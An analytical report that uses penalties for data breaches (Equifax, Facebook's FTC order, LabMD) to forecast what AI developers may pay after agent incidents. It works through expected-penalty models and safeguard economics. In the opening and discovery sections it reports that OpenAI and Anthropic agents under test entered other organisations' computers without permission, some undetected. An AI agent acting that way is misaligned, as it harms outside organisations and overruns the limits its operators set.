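# What penalties for data breaches suggest about penalties for AI agent incidents

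## Breaches, agent incidents and how penalties are forecast

A data breach occurs when people without permission obtain, or could obtain, data that an organisation holds. Examples include a thief copying a retailer's customer records and a clinic leaving its patient database open to anyone on the internet, whether or not a stranger ever finds it. Regulators, courts and private litigants have made firms pay after such events for more than twenty years, and the record of those payments is now long enough to study quantitatively.

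AI agents have no such record yet. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other software, with little human direction at each step. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions harm someone, or enter systems it had no permission to enter. The question of who pays for an incident became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, disclosed that agents being tested had entered other organisations' computers. By mid-October at least eight American states had raised the hacking in wider consumer suits against OpenAI (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). In November California sued OpenAI over the hacking itself. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking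 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Breaches and agent incidents overlap. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a press release about a subpoena, calls the hacking of Hugging Face, another AI company, a "massive artificial intelligence data breach". The label is defensible, since an agent that gets into a firm's servers may well reach the data on them. But in an ordinary breach the firm facing a penalty was the target of the attack and is at fault for weak defences, whereas in the 2026 incidents it built and ran the system that attacked others. A regulator might punish that more severely, or might find that no consumer lost anything and take no action.

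Responsibility can also be split between two firms, the developer that builds the AI system and the deployer that uses it. A developer testing its own agents is both, but if a bank runs an agent on another firm's model and something goes wrong, the bank and its supplier can each blame the other.

### Who can make a firm pay

A penalty is money a firm must pay because of an incident. It may be a regulator's fine, a court-ordered civil penalty, or a settlement, which ends a case by agreement, without a judgment and usually without an admission of fault. Several bodies can seek penalties for the same incident.

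- **Data protection authorities**, such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforce privacy law. They can order changes and impose fines up to a statutory ceiling, the highest fine the law allows.
- **The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive practices. It typically obtains a consent order, a settlement that binds the firm's future conduct, and as a rule it can seek civil penalties only from a firm that has broken such an order or a specific rule.
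- **The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)** protects American investors. It can seek civil penalties from listed companies that mislead shareholders, for example about the state of their security.
- **State attorneys general** enforce state consumer law. They can ask a court for civil penalties, for money back to those who lost it, and for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
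- **Private plaintiffs** sue for compensation or for an injunction, customers often doing so together in a class action. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, described a less usual plaintiff, a public interest law group.

The size of a penalty depends heavily on how the law calculates it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, ties its maximum fine to the firm's size, and the UK kept its own version. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum) gives the UK maximum as £17.5 million or 4% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies once turnover passes £437.5 million. California's consumer law instead sets penalties per violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the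 state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A hundred violations would come to $250,000 and a million to $2.5 billion, so the dispute over what counts as one violation can affect the total far more than the amount charged for each.

Enforcers also demand things other than money. A coalition of states led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it was able to run them in a controlled way. For a firm whose business is training models, such a halt could cost more than any fine. That cost is seldom made public, and counts of penalties leave it out.

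### Forecasting from a reference class

Lawyers normally predict the outcome of a case from the statute and the earlier decisions under it, but that method gives little guidance for agent incidents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found lawmakers and legal experts debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main American anti-hacking statute), FTC rules or a new federal law, with no clear-cut answer. The anti-hacking statute punishes intentional access, and it is hard to say who at a developer intended what its agent did. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

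The alternative is to set the legal theory aside at first and ask what usually happened in similar events. The forecaster picks a reference class, a set of similar past events, and finds the base rate, the share of them that had a given outcome. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 publicly known breaches led to a penalty. The base rate is then 3%, and the forecaster starts there for the next breach and adjusts the forecast only for good reasons.

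The main difficulty is choosing the class. Suppose that 50 of those 1,000 breaches struck very large consumer firms, and that 10 of those 50 led to penalties. The rate for that class is 20%. A leading AI developer looks more like the 50 than like the 1,000, which favors the narrower class, but its rate is based on only ten penalties, and two more or two fewer would move it by four percentage points. No rule settles which class to use, so it is sensible to compute both rates and say which one the forecast relies on.

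Breaches may be the wrong reference class for agent incidents. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's review of estimates of what cyber incidents cost, concludes that cyber losses and other business losses, such as those from fraud or faulty products, arise from different processes and need separate models. Agent incidents might differ from breaches in the same way. The review also warns against predicting from past counts alone, because attackers change their methods. Past penalties have a similar limitation, because laws change. Until 2018 the ICO could fine at most £500,000, so an average of its earlier fines could not have exceeded that amount and would have been a poor guide to what the new law allowed. A base rate is still a better starting point than a guess about how angry a regulator feels.

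### The expected penalty, stage by stage

A single base rate hides the steps by which an incident turns into a payment. Four things have to happen. The incident must become known, someone must open a case, the case must end in a penalty, and the penalty must survive appeal. The expected penalty is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its average size if it comes, and the probability is the product of the four stages:

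expected penalty = P(known) × P(case) × P(penalty) × P(survives) × average size

Each probability assumes that the stage before it has already happened. P(case) is the chance of a case given that the incident is known, which is much higher than the chance of a case for any incident at all. With invented numbers:

| Stage | Probability of this stage | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The incident becomes known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
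| Someone opens a case | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The case ends in a penalty | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The penalty survives appeal | 0.8 | 0.04 |

If the average surviving penalty is $25 million, the expected penalty is 0.04 × $25 million, or $1 million. This is an average across all firms with such an incident. Out of a hundred, about 96 pay nothing and four pay around $25 million each. If an appeal reduces a fine without cancelling it, the average surviving penalty includes the reduced amount.

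The first stage is easy to overlook, and for agents it may be the weakest. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the organisations concerned said they had not previously detected the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relates OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. If both sides miss an incident, or the only side that notices keeps quiet, the process stops at the first stage.

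In the table, a firm that discloses its own incident raises the first probability from 0.5 to 1 and so doubles its expected penalty to $2 million. Unless enforcers punish concealment separately or are more lenient with firms that disclose, a firm lowers its expected penalty by staying silent.

A forecast also depends on how many of the four stages an incident has already passed. All four still apply to a future incident. If an incident is public and already in court, the first two have happened, and the invented figures give 0.5 × 0.8 × $25 million, or $10 million. That is ten times the forecast for a future incident, even though both forecasts assume equally strict courts.

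When several enforcers can act, each has its own chain, and the expected amounts are added together. An expected $1 million from a regulator and an expected $1 million from a class action total $2 million, even though both depend on the incident coming to light and are therefore likely to occur together or not at all.

### When a safeguard pays for the firm

The expected penalty matters because it enters the firm's decision about prevention. A safeguard pays for the firm only if

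cost of the safeguard < cut in incident probability × (the firm's own loss + expected penalty)

The firm's own loss covers repairs, downtime, lawyers and customers who leave. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of an incident this year from 10% to 4%, the firm's own loss from an incident would be $3 million, and the expected penalty is the $1 million worked out above. The safeguard is then worth 0.06 × $4 million, or $240,000, to the firm. Without the penalty it would be worth $180,000. A firm that looks only at money will therefore buy the safeguard at $200,000 because of the penalty, but won't buy it at $500,000.

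Suppose the incident would also do $30 million of harm to people outside the firm. The safeguard would then prevent 0.06 × $33 million, or $1.98 million, of expected harm to the firm and outsiders combined. This sum excludes the penalty, which only moves money from one party to another. The benefit to society is nearly four times the safeguard's $500,000 cost, yet the firm still refuses it, even if nobody there is malicious or careless.

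Koutroumpis and colleagues argue that firms spend too little on security because customers and employees lose valuable personal data in a breach, while the firm's operations often suffer little. Data protection law, they say, shifts part of the cost back to the firm that could have prevented the breach. The California Attorney General makes much the same argument about agents, contending that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The gap between the harm to others and the harm to the firm could be wider for agents than for breaches. A retailer's customers can take their business elsewhere after a breach, but an organisation whose servers an agent enters during a test may never have been the developer's customer. However, a notorious incident also harms the developer, and OpenAI says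 it has strengthened its safeguards since July, though no court has yet ordered it to pay.

For the firm to buy the $500,000 safeguard, its own loss and the expected penalty must together exceed $500,000 ÷ 0.06, or about $8.3 million. The firm's own loss is $3 million, so the expected penalty must exceed about $5.3 million. Because an incident has only a 4% chance of ending in payment, the actual penalty would have to be about $133 million. Under a ceiling of 4% of turnover, a regulator could not lawfully impose that penalty on a firm with turnover below $3.3 billion. For the expected penalty to equal the whole $30 million of outside harm, the actual penalty would have to be $750 million.

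Raising the probabilities allows a smaller penalty to have the same expected value. If every incident came to light and half of them led to a case, the chance of payment would rise from 4% to 20%, and a penalty of about $27 million would be enough. Duties to report incidents and staff to investigate them can therefore substitute for enormous fines. If the expected penalty exceeds the harm, however, firms overspend on precautions or give up useful work.

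All of this assumes that a firm knows roughly how well its safeguards work and how likely a penalty is, but developers of new kinds of agents may know neither.

### Why famous cases mislead

The data breach penalties that most people have heard of are very large, because small penalties rarely make news and a breach that leads to no case has no penalty to report. In the earlier example of 1,000 known breaches and 30 penalties, suppose that ten of the penalties averaged $100 million and the other twenty averaged $1 million. The expected penalty per known breach is then about $1 million. Someone who had read only about the ten largest penalties would conclude that a breach costs a firm $100 million, which is about a hundred times too high.

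Real data on costs have this lopsided shape. In one collection of 921 cyber incidents that CISA reviewed, the mean cost was $7.84 million and the median was $250,000. The largest incident cost $750 million, about a tenth of the total for all 921. These figures include costs of every kind. Penalties alone are probably even more lopsided, because most incidents don't lead to any.

Even a large incident database includes only some incidents. The mean cost of an incident in the American databases that CISA compared ranged from $394,000 to $19.9 million, partly because their compilers had gathered different incidents. CISA's economists also found no defensible way to estimate what fraction of incidents goes unreported. A penalty rate measured on public breaches therefore covers only the last three stages of the chain, since every listed breach has already passed the first. Anyone forecasting penalties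 for incidents in general has to multiply that rate by the chance of discovery, which is largely guesswork.

Famous cases are still useful because they are the ones with published orders, appeals and reasons, which show what enforcers punish and how an opening demand shrinks or grows before the final sum is set. The largest AI developers may also resemble the famous defendants more closely than they resemble the typical breached firm. But famous cases don't show how often breaches lead to penalties, so a forecast also needs a count of all known breaches, including the many for which nobody paid anything.

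## Equifax and the settlement over 147 million people's records

Equifax is one of the three large American credit bureaus, which compile people's borrowing and payment histories and sell reports on them to lenders. People don't usually choose to be in its files. In 2017 intruders stole its data on about 147 million Americans, and the resulting case ended in a settlement. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement, Certifying Settlement Class* (2020), Thomas Thrash, the judge who approved the consumers' part of the case, called it the largest data breach settlement in history. Equifax is a listed company with public accounts, so outsiders can compare what it paid with what it spent on technology before and after.

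### An unpatched flaw

In March 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security circulated a notice about a critical flaw in software that Equifax used. The company's security team ordered staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours but, the FTC (2019) alleges, did not check that they had. One system, the database that handled consumers' inquiries about their credit data, stayed unpatched. Intruders had access from mid-May, according to Equifax's *2019 Annual Report* (2020). They found administrators' credentials stored in plain text and could use them to reach far more of the network, because Equifax had not isolated its database servers from one another. The security team noticed suspicious traffic only in late July, and Equifax announced the breach about six weeks later, on September 7. The intruders had taken the names and birth dates of at least 147 million people, 145.5 million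 Social Security numbers and the details of 209,000 payment cards.

American prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military over the theft. Being the victim of a foreign military did not protect Equifax from regulators, who faulted its own defences. The FTC accused it of an unfair practice for lacking basic protections, and of a deceptive practice for claiming in its privacy policy that it had reasonable safeguards. Equifax denied wrongdoing, and no court found any, according to the official settlement website.

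### What Equifax paid

Consumers and banks filed more than 300 class actions, which a judicial panel sent to Judge Thrash in Atlanta. On July 22, 2019, Equifax announced a settlement with the consumers, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and the attorneys general of 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The FTC said Equifax would pay at least $575 million and at most $700 million.

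| Part of the settlement | Amount | Per affected person | Share of 2018 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer fund | $300 million | $2.04 | 8.8% |
| Payments to states | $175 million | $1.19 | 5.1% |
| Federal civil penalty | $100 million | $0.68 | 2.9% |
| Minimum total | $575 million | $3.91 | 16.9% |
| Maximum total | $700 million | $4.76 | 20.5% |

The maximum includes $125 million that Equifax had to add only if the first payment into the fund ran out, so the minimum is the safer figure to use. Equifax's revenue in 2018, the last full year before the settlement, was $3.41 billion.

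Equifax paid the whole federal penalty to the CFPB because the FTC can rarely fine a firm for a first violation. The CFPB's *Stipulated Order* (2019) is based on the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which applies to firms that deal in consumer financial products. An AI developer with equally poor security would ordinarily fall outside that law, so the $175 million Equifax paid to the states is the more useful precedent for such a developer.

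The British and European ceiling of 4% of turnover would have limited a fine on Equifax to about $136 million. Equifax paid American governments twice that, $275 million, not counting compensation for consumers. The total was that high because several enforcers collected at once, though none took an extraordinary sum.

The class settlement set the consumer fund at $380.5 million. That is $80.5 million more than the FTC's figure, and the difference equals the most that the consumers' lawyers could draw from the fund in fees and expenses. Equifax recorded $800.9 million of losses in 2019 from lawsuits and investigations over the breach, after insurance. By early 2020 it had also settled, or agreed in principle to settle, with shareholders, banks and the two states that had sued it separately. CU Times' *Judge Signs Off on Equifax's $7.75M Settlement With Financial Institutions* (2020) puts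 the banks' share at $7.75 million, including legal fees. The $800.9 million is probably the better number for estimating an expected penalty, because a firm weighing its risks cares about the total cost. It comes to $5.45 per affected person and 23% of a year's revenue.

### What claimants were promised and what they received

Equifax agreed to offer everyone affected up to ten years of free credit monitoring, a service that alerts people to changes in their credit files. It would also repay documented losses of up to $20,000 a person and pay $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent dealing with the breach. People who already had monitoring could take up to $125 in cash instead. Journalists and social media users publicized the $125, often without mentioning that it was only for people who already had monitoring.

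The negotiators had capped that cash option at $31 million. Fortune (2019) calculated that the money would pay $125 to no more than 248,000 people, and that two million claimants would get $15.50 each. Millions of claims arrived within days. By July 31, nine days after announcing the settlement, the FTC was telling people that they would be disappointed by the cash and should choose monitoring.

A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in June 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case that November, as Honaker (2022) reported for a site that tracks class actions. Payments arrived more than five years after the breach became public. In December 2022 KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, judged that most recipients had probably got less than $10. One recipient, in Proteus-Cyber's *I Got A Measly $14.90 From Equifax's Data Breach Settlement*, had heard of payments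 as low as $2.64, though such anecdotes are less reliable than the administrator's accounts.

Equifax puts the total cash paid to claimants at about $70 million, including payments for losses, lost time and the $125 option. That is about 48 cents for each person affected, and less than the $77.5 million Judge Thrash awarded the consumers' lawyers.

Much of the remaining money was for credit monitoring, and estimates of its value differ widely. Judge Thrash started from the retail price, $24.99 a month for the main service, and valued the 3.3 million claims filed by December 2019 at roughly $6 billion. Two objectors valued the same claims at $15 million, or about $5 each, arguing that free monitoring was already widely available. The retail price surely overstates the benefit to people who would never have paid it, and only about 2% of those affected had asked for the service even when it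 was free. But the objectors' $5 figure was also an assertion, and the judge rejected it.

He also rejected the complaint that consumers had lost a promised $125. He wrote that the cash option was a modest alternative for people who did not need monitoring, and that he would have approved the settlement without it. He was plainly right about affordability, since paying $125 to all 147 million people would have cost $18.4 billion, more than five times Equifax's yearly revenue.

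### Mandated security spending

The FTC's order requires Equifax to run a comprehensive security programme and, every year, to assess its risks and have its board certify compliance. An outside assessor must examine the programme every two years. The FTC can approve or refuse the assessor. The assessor has to sample records and interview employees independently, and name the evidence behind each conclusion.

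The class settlement also requires Equifax to spend at least $1 billion over five years on data security and related technology. An independent assessor oversees this work, and the court can enforce the commitment. The banks obtained a further $25 million of security spending over two years.

Judge Thrash put the minimum cost of the settlement to Equifax at $1.38 billion, but that includes $1 billion Equifax would spend on its own data security. This spending is not a penalty in the ordinary sense, because Equifax keeps what it buys. It is an added cost only to the extent that Equifax would not have spent the money anyway.

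Equifax's own statements suggest that it would have spent most of the settlement's required minimum anyway. In *Written Testimony of Mark Begor* (2019), submitted to a House committee that February, Equifax's chief executive put the increase in technology spending at $1.25 billion over the three years from 2018 to 2020, for a total of about $1 billion a year. The settlement's minimum averages $200 million a year. The two figures are not quite comparable, since a technology budget pays for much besides security, but the settlement also counts "related technology", a loose phrase that would probably cover a good part of Equifax's programme. Begor's figures also imply that Equifax would have spent a little under $600 million a year on technology without the programme, since $3 billion over three years less the $1.25 billion increase leaves $1.75 billion.

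Equifax's accounts show that its spending rose mostly before the settlement. Capital spending rose by 72% in the year before it, from $214 million in 2017 to $368 million in 2018, and by 2% in the settlement year, to $376 million in 2019. Equifax also attributed about $307 million of its higher operating expenses in 2018 to technology and data security, and reported a much smaller further rise in 2019.

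None of these figures separates security spending from other spending, before or after the breach. When Equifax presented the programme to investors in February 2019, it listed faster delivery of new products among the benefits. By March 2026 Equifax (2026) was describing a $3 billion "security and technology transformation", including a new cloud platform, as "principally complete". It is unknown how much of the $3 billion was spent on protecting data.

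A firm can also meet a minimum set in dollars and still buy the wrong things. This makes the assessments more important, because an assessor can check whether staff now install patches on time. But the assessments cover only security. The CFPB later imposed a $15 million penalty on Equifax, recorded in the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, for mishandling consumers' disputes and for selling inaccurate credit scores after it put test code into a live system.

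### Whether the penalty caused the spending

Equifax reached the settlement in July 2019, so it cannot have caused an increase in 2018. Even the preliminary agreement with the consumers' lawyers dates from March 30, 2019, a month after Begor gave Congress his figures. Equifax (2020) told shareholders that the programme was management's own "bold decision in 2018".

Management had plenty of reasons to make it. Begor became chief executive in April 2018, and that year Equifax also hired a new head of security and added nearly 1,000 IT and security staff. Equifax had also lost compliance certifications because of the breach. These formally confirm that a company's systems meet a given standard, and business customers often insist on them. Equifax had regained most of them by the end of 2018. Congress was also applying pressure and had already passed a law making credit freezes free.

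Equifax's customers mostly stayed, and its total revenue rose by 1% in 2018. Revenue from its consumer division fell by 8%, but Equifax had stopped advertising its consumer products in the United States, so the fall doesn't reliably measure lost trust. If commercial pressure drove the programme, it came more from the fear of losing customers than from actual losses.

The dates do not rule out enforcement as a cause of the spending, however. By early April 2019 Equifax and the consumers' lawyers had been negotiating for more than 18 months, so talks began within about a month of the announcement. The managers who planned the programme knew that regulators were investigating and that hundreds of lawsuits were pending. A firm in that position has good reason to spend early, both to look reformed and so that it can promise in a settlement what it already intends to do. An expected penalty can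 therefore change a firm's behaviour well before the firm pays anything. One company's accounts cannot show how much of the $1.25 billion was due to the expected penalty, because they offer no comparison with a similar firm that suffered the same breach but faced no regulators. Studies across many firms can better answer that question.

Some of the effects clearly came from enforcement. Equifax would not have paid governments $275 million voluntarily, and regulators' demands raised the class fund from $310 million to $380.5 million. The settlement also required outside assessments, yearly certification by the board, and continued spending after 2020, when the announced programme was due to end and a later management might have cut the budget. The same distinction will matter for AI developers. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards since July 2026. If a future settlement required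 those same measures, enforcement would add the outside checks and the duty to keep the measures in place.

### Strong enforcement or weak

Simons (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Joseph Simons*, called the settlement historic, and it was historic compared with earlier breach cases. The $380.5 million fund alone exceeded the total consumers had recovered in data breach settlements over the previous ten years. The fund came to $2.59 a person, against $1.44 in the settlement with Anthem, a health insurer that paid $115 million over the records of about 80 million people. The $575 million nearly equaled Equifax's 2017 profit of $587 million, and the charges for breach cases pushed the company to a net loss of $399 million in 2019. The consumers' lawyers won their part of the settlement with claims that might well have failed. Equifax argued that Georgia law imposed no duty to safeguard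 personal information, and Judge Thrash saw a serious risk that many or all of the consumers would get nothing if the case went on.

The minimum settlement comes to only $3.91 for each person affected, which pays for about nine minutes of their time at the settlement's own rate of $25 an hour. If each of the 147 million had spent one hour checking accounts and freezing credit files, the lost time would have been worth $3.7 billion, more than six times the minimum settlement. Equifax collected $125 million from its cyber insurance, more than the whole federal penalty. It paid shareholders $189 million in dividends in the year of the settlement, about the same as the year before.

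Much depends on how much harm the breach did. Equifax maintains in *Settlement Claims Administrator Sending Cash Payments* that there is no evidence anyone has used the stolen data. That is plausible if the thieves were soldiers gathering intelligence, who would have had little interest in opening credit cards. But such evidence would be hard to find even if the data had been used, because victims of identity theft can rarely tell which breach exposed their data. Equifax itself had told the court that nobody could plausibly prove their injuries came from this breach and not another.

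Lost time is easier to estimate, but the estimate still depends on how many people lost it. If only the 15 million people who had filed claims by December 2019 lost an hour each, their time was worth $375 million at $25 an hour, and the $575 million settlement more than covered it. If all 147 million people lost an hour, the settlement covered less than a sixth of the value of their time. Because many breaches end without any penalty, a penalty has to exceed the harm to deter, and $575 million does so only on a low estimate of what the 147 million lost.

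## Facebook and the five-billion-dollar penalty for breaking an order

Two days after Equifax announced its settlement in July 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, the most any company had paid for violating consumers' privacy. Equifax's federal penalty had gone to the CFPB, but the FTC itself could fine Facebook because the company had been under an FTC order since 2012 and, the agency alleged, had broken it. The case concerned Facebook's own settings rather than hacking. They let outside developers collect data that users believed they had restricted.

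### An order first, then a penalty

Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the FTC its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that when the agency brings a Section 5 case before its own administrative judge, it can win only a cease-and-desist order. If the firm later breaks that order, or a consent order, the FTC can seek civil penalties in court. Some specific laws, such as the one on children's online privacy, carry penalties for a first violation, as do FTC rules that define a particular practice as unfair or deceptive, but none of these covers careless data security in general.

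The maximum penalty in 2019 was $42,530 per violation, according to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019). Chopra was one of the two commissioners who voted against the Facebook settlement. The statute treats each day of a continuing failure to obey as a separate violation, so one deception lasting from December 2012 to June 2018, about 2,000 days, would have carried a maximum of roughly $85 million. If each of the 185 million people who used Facebook daily in the United States and Canada had counted as a violation instead, the maximum would have been $7.9 trillion. The legal maximum therefore gave the negotiators almost no guidance. Courts that set these penalties weigh the harm to the public, the firm's gains, its ability to pay, its good or bad faith, and the need to uphold the FTC's authority.

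### The 2012 order and Cambridge Analytica

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of making private friend lists public without users' approval, and of giving apps access to nearly all of a user's personal data after promising that apps would get only what they needed. Facebook settled without paying anything. The order, which became final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting how private or secure users' information was and required a privacy programme with an outside assessment every two years.

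The FTC alleges that Facebook was breaking the order within months. Apps could collect data about their users' friends. Facebook had disclosed this on its main privacy page in May 2012, but it removed the disclosure four months after the order became final and kept sharing the data. Friends' apps could collect data even about people who chose the strictest sharing settings, unless those people found a separate page and opted out there. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end the practice, but it gave existing apps another year, and some developers kept their access until at least June 2018. Chopra, citing internal documents, adds that Facebook let apps collect excessive data if they spent enough on advertising and cut off apps that spent less.

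One of the existing apps, a personality quiz, gathered data from about 87 million profiles, most of them belonging to friends of the people who took the quiz. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that profiled American voters. News reports revealed this in March 2018, and the FTC opened its investigation the same month.

Throughout these years, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy programme under the 2012 order, but its assessments did not stop the sharing. Outside checks were also one of the main things that enforcement added in the Equifax settlement, and they could fail in the same way.

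### How much it cost Facebook

Facebook made a profit of $18.5 billion in 2019, after the penalty, on revenue of $70.7 billion. The $5 billion penalty was 7% of that revenue, or about 26 days' worth, and roughly a fifth of what the company would otherwise have earned. It was 9% of revenue in 2018, the last full year before the settlement. Equifax paid governments $275 million, which was 8% of its 2018 revenue, so Facebook's penalty was 18 times larger in dollars but about the same relative to revenue.

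Polonetsky (2019), the head of a privacy think tank, pointed out in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky* that the penalty was more than twice what a European regulator could impose under the GDPR. That is right for a single fine, which would have been capped at 4% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or $2.2 billion. Chopra thought the comparison was misleading because Facebook was accused of many violations over many years, which could have exposed it to far larger fines in Europe.

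Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty leaked in July 2019, as MIT Technology Review noted. In April, Facebook had set aside $3 billion and warned that the total could reach $5 billion. The leak confirmed the top of that range and removed the risk of a larger penalty, so the rise does not show that investors thought the penalty trivial. A fair measure of what the penalty cost shareholders would have to start in March 2018, but the price then also reflected the scandal itself.

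### The dissent and the majority's reply

The commissioners split three to two along party lines, with the Republicans in favor (Common Dreams, 2019). "Breaking the law has to be riskier than following it," Chopra wrote, and he doubted that $5 billion met that standard. In 2012 Google had paid $22.5 million for breaking its own FTC order, more than five times the $4 million the agency thought Google had gained. The majority gave no such estimate for Facebook. Chopra believed that Facebook's gains alone were well above $5 billion, but he gave no calculation. Facebook earned about $56 billion in profit from 2013 through 2018, so its gains would match the penalty if the violations produced about 9% of that profit. That is plausible because Facebook's growth on mobile phones depended on app developers, but nobody has shown it.

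Chopra also objected to the settlement's terms. It released Facebook from all claims that it had broken the 2012 order, including claims the FTC did not yet know about. It also protected Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and other executives, although the majority cited no sworn testimony from any of them. It set no limit on how much data Facebook could collect. He compared this to telling carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of ordering them to install seatbelts. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have taken Facebook to court.

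Speaking for the majority, Wilson answered in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019) that the FTC could not legally remove Zuckerberg and had to tie its remedies to the violations in its complaint. She said Congress should decide what data companies may collect, and asked it to let the FTC fine companies for a first privacy violation. The majority also argued that the outcome of a trial would have been uncertain. Chopra agreed, but thought a trial was just as risky for Facebook. TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of regulation, criticized the settlement from the opposite side, saying that the 2012 order was unrelated to Cambridge Analytica and that the majority had not explained why the order applied.

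TechFreedom's complaint is useful for forecasting because a broad first order does make it easier for an enforcer to treat a later failure as a violation, even when the conduct is different.

### What changed inside the company

The 2019 order lasts 20 years. It created a privacy committee of independent directors, and compliance officers whom only that committee can remove. Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter and faces personal penalties, including criminal ones, for a false certification. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and, within 30 days of discovery, report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. The FTC can dismiss the assessor, who must gather evidence independently.

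Chopra expected little from the committee. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60% of shareholders' votes, less than the two-thirds needed to remove a member, but he could influence who sat on the body that nominated members. The committee also cannot veto management decisions. The duty to certify is probably stronger, because it gives one named person a reason to ask questions before signing.

Meta, Facebook's name since 2021, said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme between 2019 and January 2025. That is more than the penalty, but only a little over 1% of the company's revenue from 2019 through 2024. Enforcement probably explains more of the spending here than at Equifax, where most of the increase came before the settlement. Still, Meta reported the total itself, and new privacy laws in California and elsewhere would have required some of the spending anyway.

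In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the new order too. It accused the company of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app, and of giving some developers access to data after promising to stop. Meta called this a political stunt. The FTC used a procedure for reopening an order, which can add restrictions but not fines, rather than suing for penalties. It proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data about users under 18. In November 2026 the two sides were still disputing who had the authority to decide. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that month that only the judge's court had jurisdiction over the settlement.

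The FTC's release of the executives did not protect them from their own shareholders, who had meanwhile sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers in Delaware. The shareholders argued that the defendants had let the company break the 2012 order and should personally repay it about $8 billion. The defendants denied wrongdoing and settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial and before Zuckerberg testified.

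### Two rulings that limit the FTC

Before 2021 the FTC could get money for first offences without imposing a fine. Section 13(b) of its statute lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades courts had read that as also letting them order refunds and the surrender of profits. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), when it unanimously reversed a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender and held that Section 13(b) covers only injunctions.

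The FTC must now win an administrative case first and then bring a second case in court under Section 19 of the FTC Act, where it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Leaving a server unpatched or testing an AI agent with poor isolation is careless but hardly dishonest. The FTC could more easily meet this standard against a developer that lied about its safeguards.

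The decision left penalties for broken orders intact, so it widened the gap between what a firm can be made to pay for a first failure and for a second. It also weakened part of Chopra's case, because he had assumed that the FTC could use Section 13(b) to take Facebook's gains in addition to a penalty. A separate provision still allows courts to grant "further equitable relief" when they enforce a final order, so the FTC may still be able to take gains from firms already under one.

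The other ruling concerned LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. A file-sharing program on a billing manager's computer exposed a file on 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services by falsely claiming that the file was spreading online. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file. The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the resulting case because the agency had not proved that consumers were harmed or likely to be. The commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had stopped operating by then, to install a reasonable security programme.

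In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018), the appeals court threw out the order because it did not require LabMD to stop any particular unfair practice. The court objected to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", in a passage quoted by the legal blog TeachPrivacy. Breaking an order can bring severe penalties, so a firm must be able to tell what would break it. The court did not settle whether poor security is itself an unfair practice.

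The ruling binds courts in only three states, but a firm that does business in any of them can bring its challenge there. *FTC Points to Three Key Changes*, from the law firm Hunton, describes how the FTC responded by writing more specific requirements into its orders. Specific orders are easier to enforce, but they cover less. For example, an order requiring a developer to block its test agents from the open internet would be clear, but it might not apply when an agent misuses a customer's password. A ban on misleading the public avoids much of this difficulty because it is both broad and fairly definite. Such a ban gave the FTC its strongest claims against Facebook.

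### Enforcers that need no earlier order

State attorneys general can seek penalties for a first violation. In December 2019, Chopra told a meeting of them that "the ball really is in your court" on Facebook (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*). The states have since obtained far more from the company than the FTC did.

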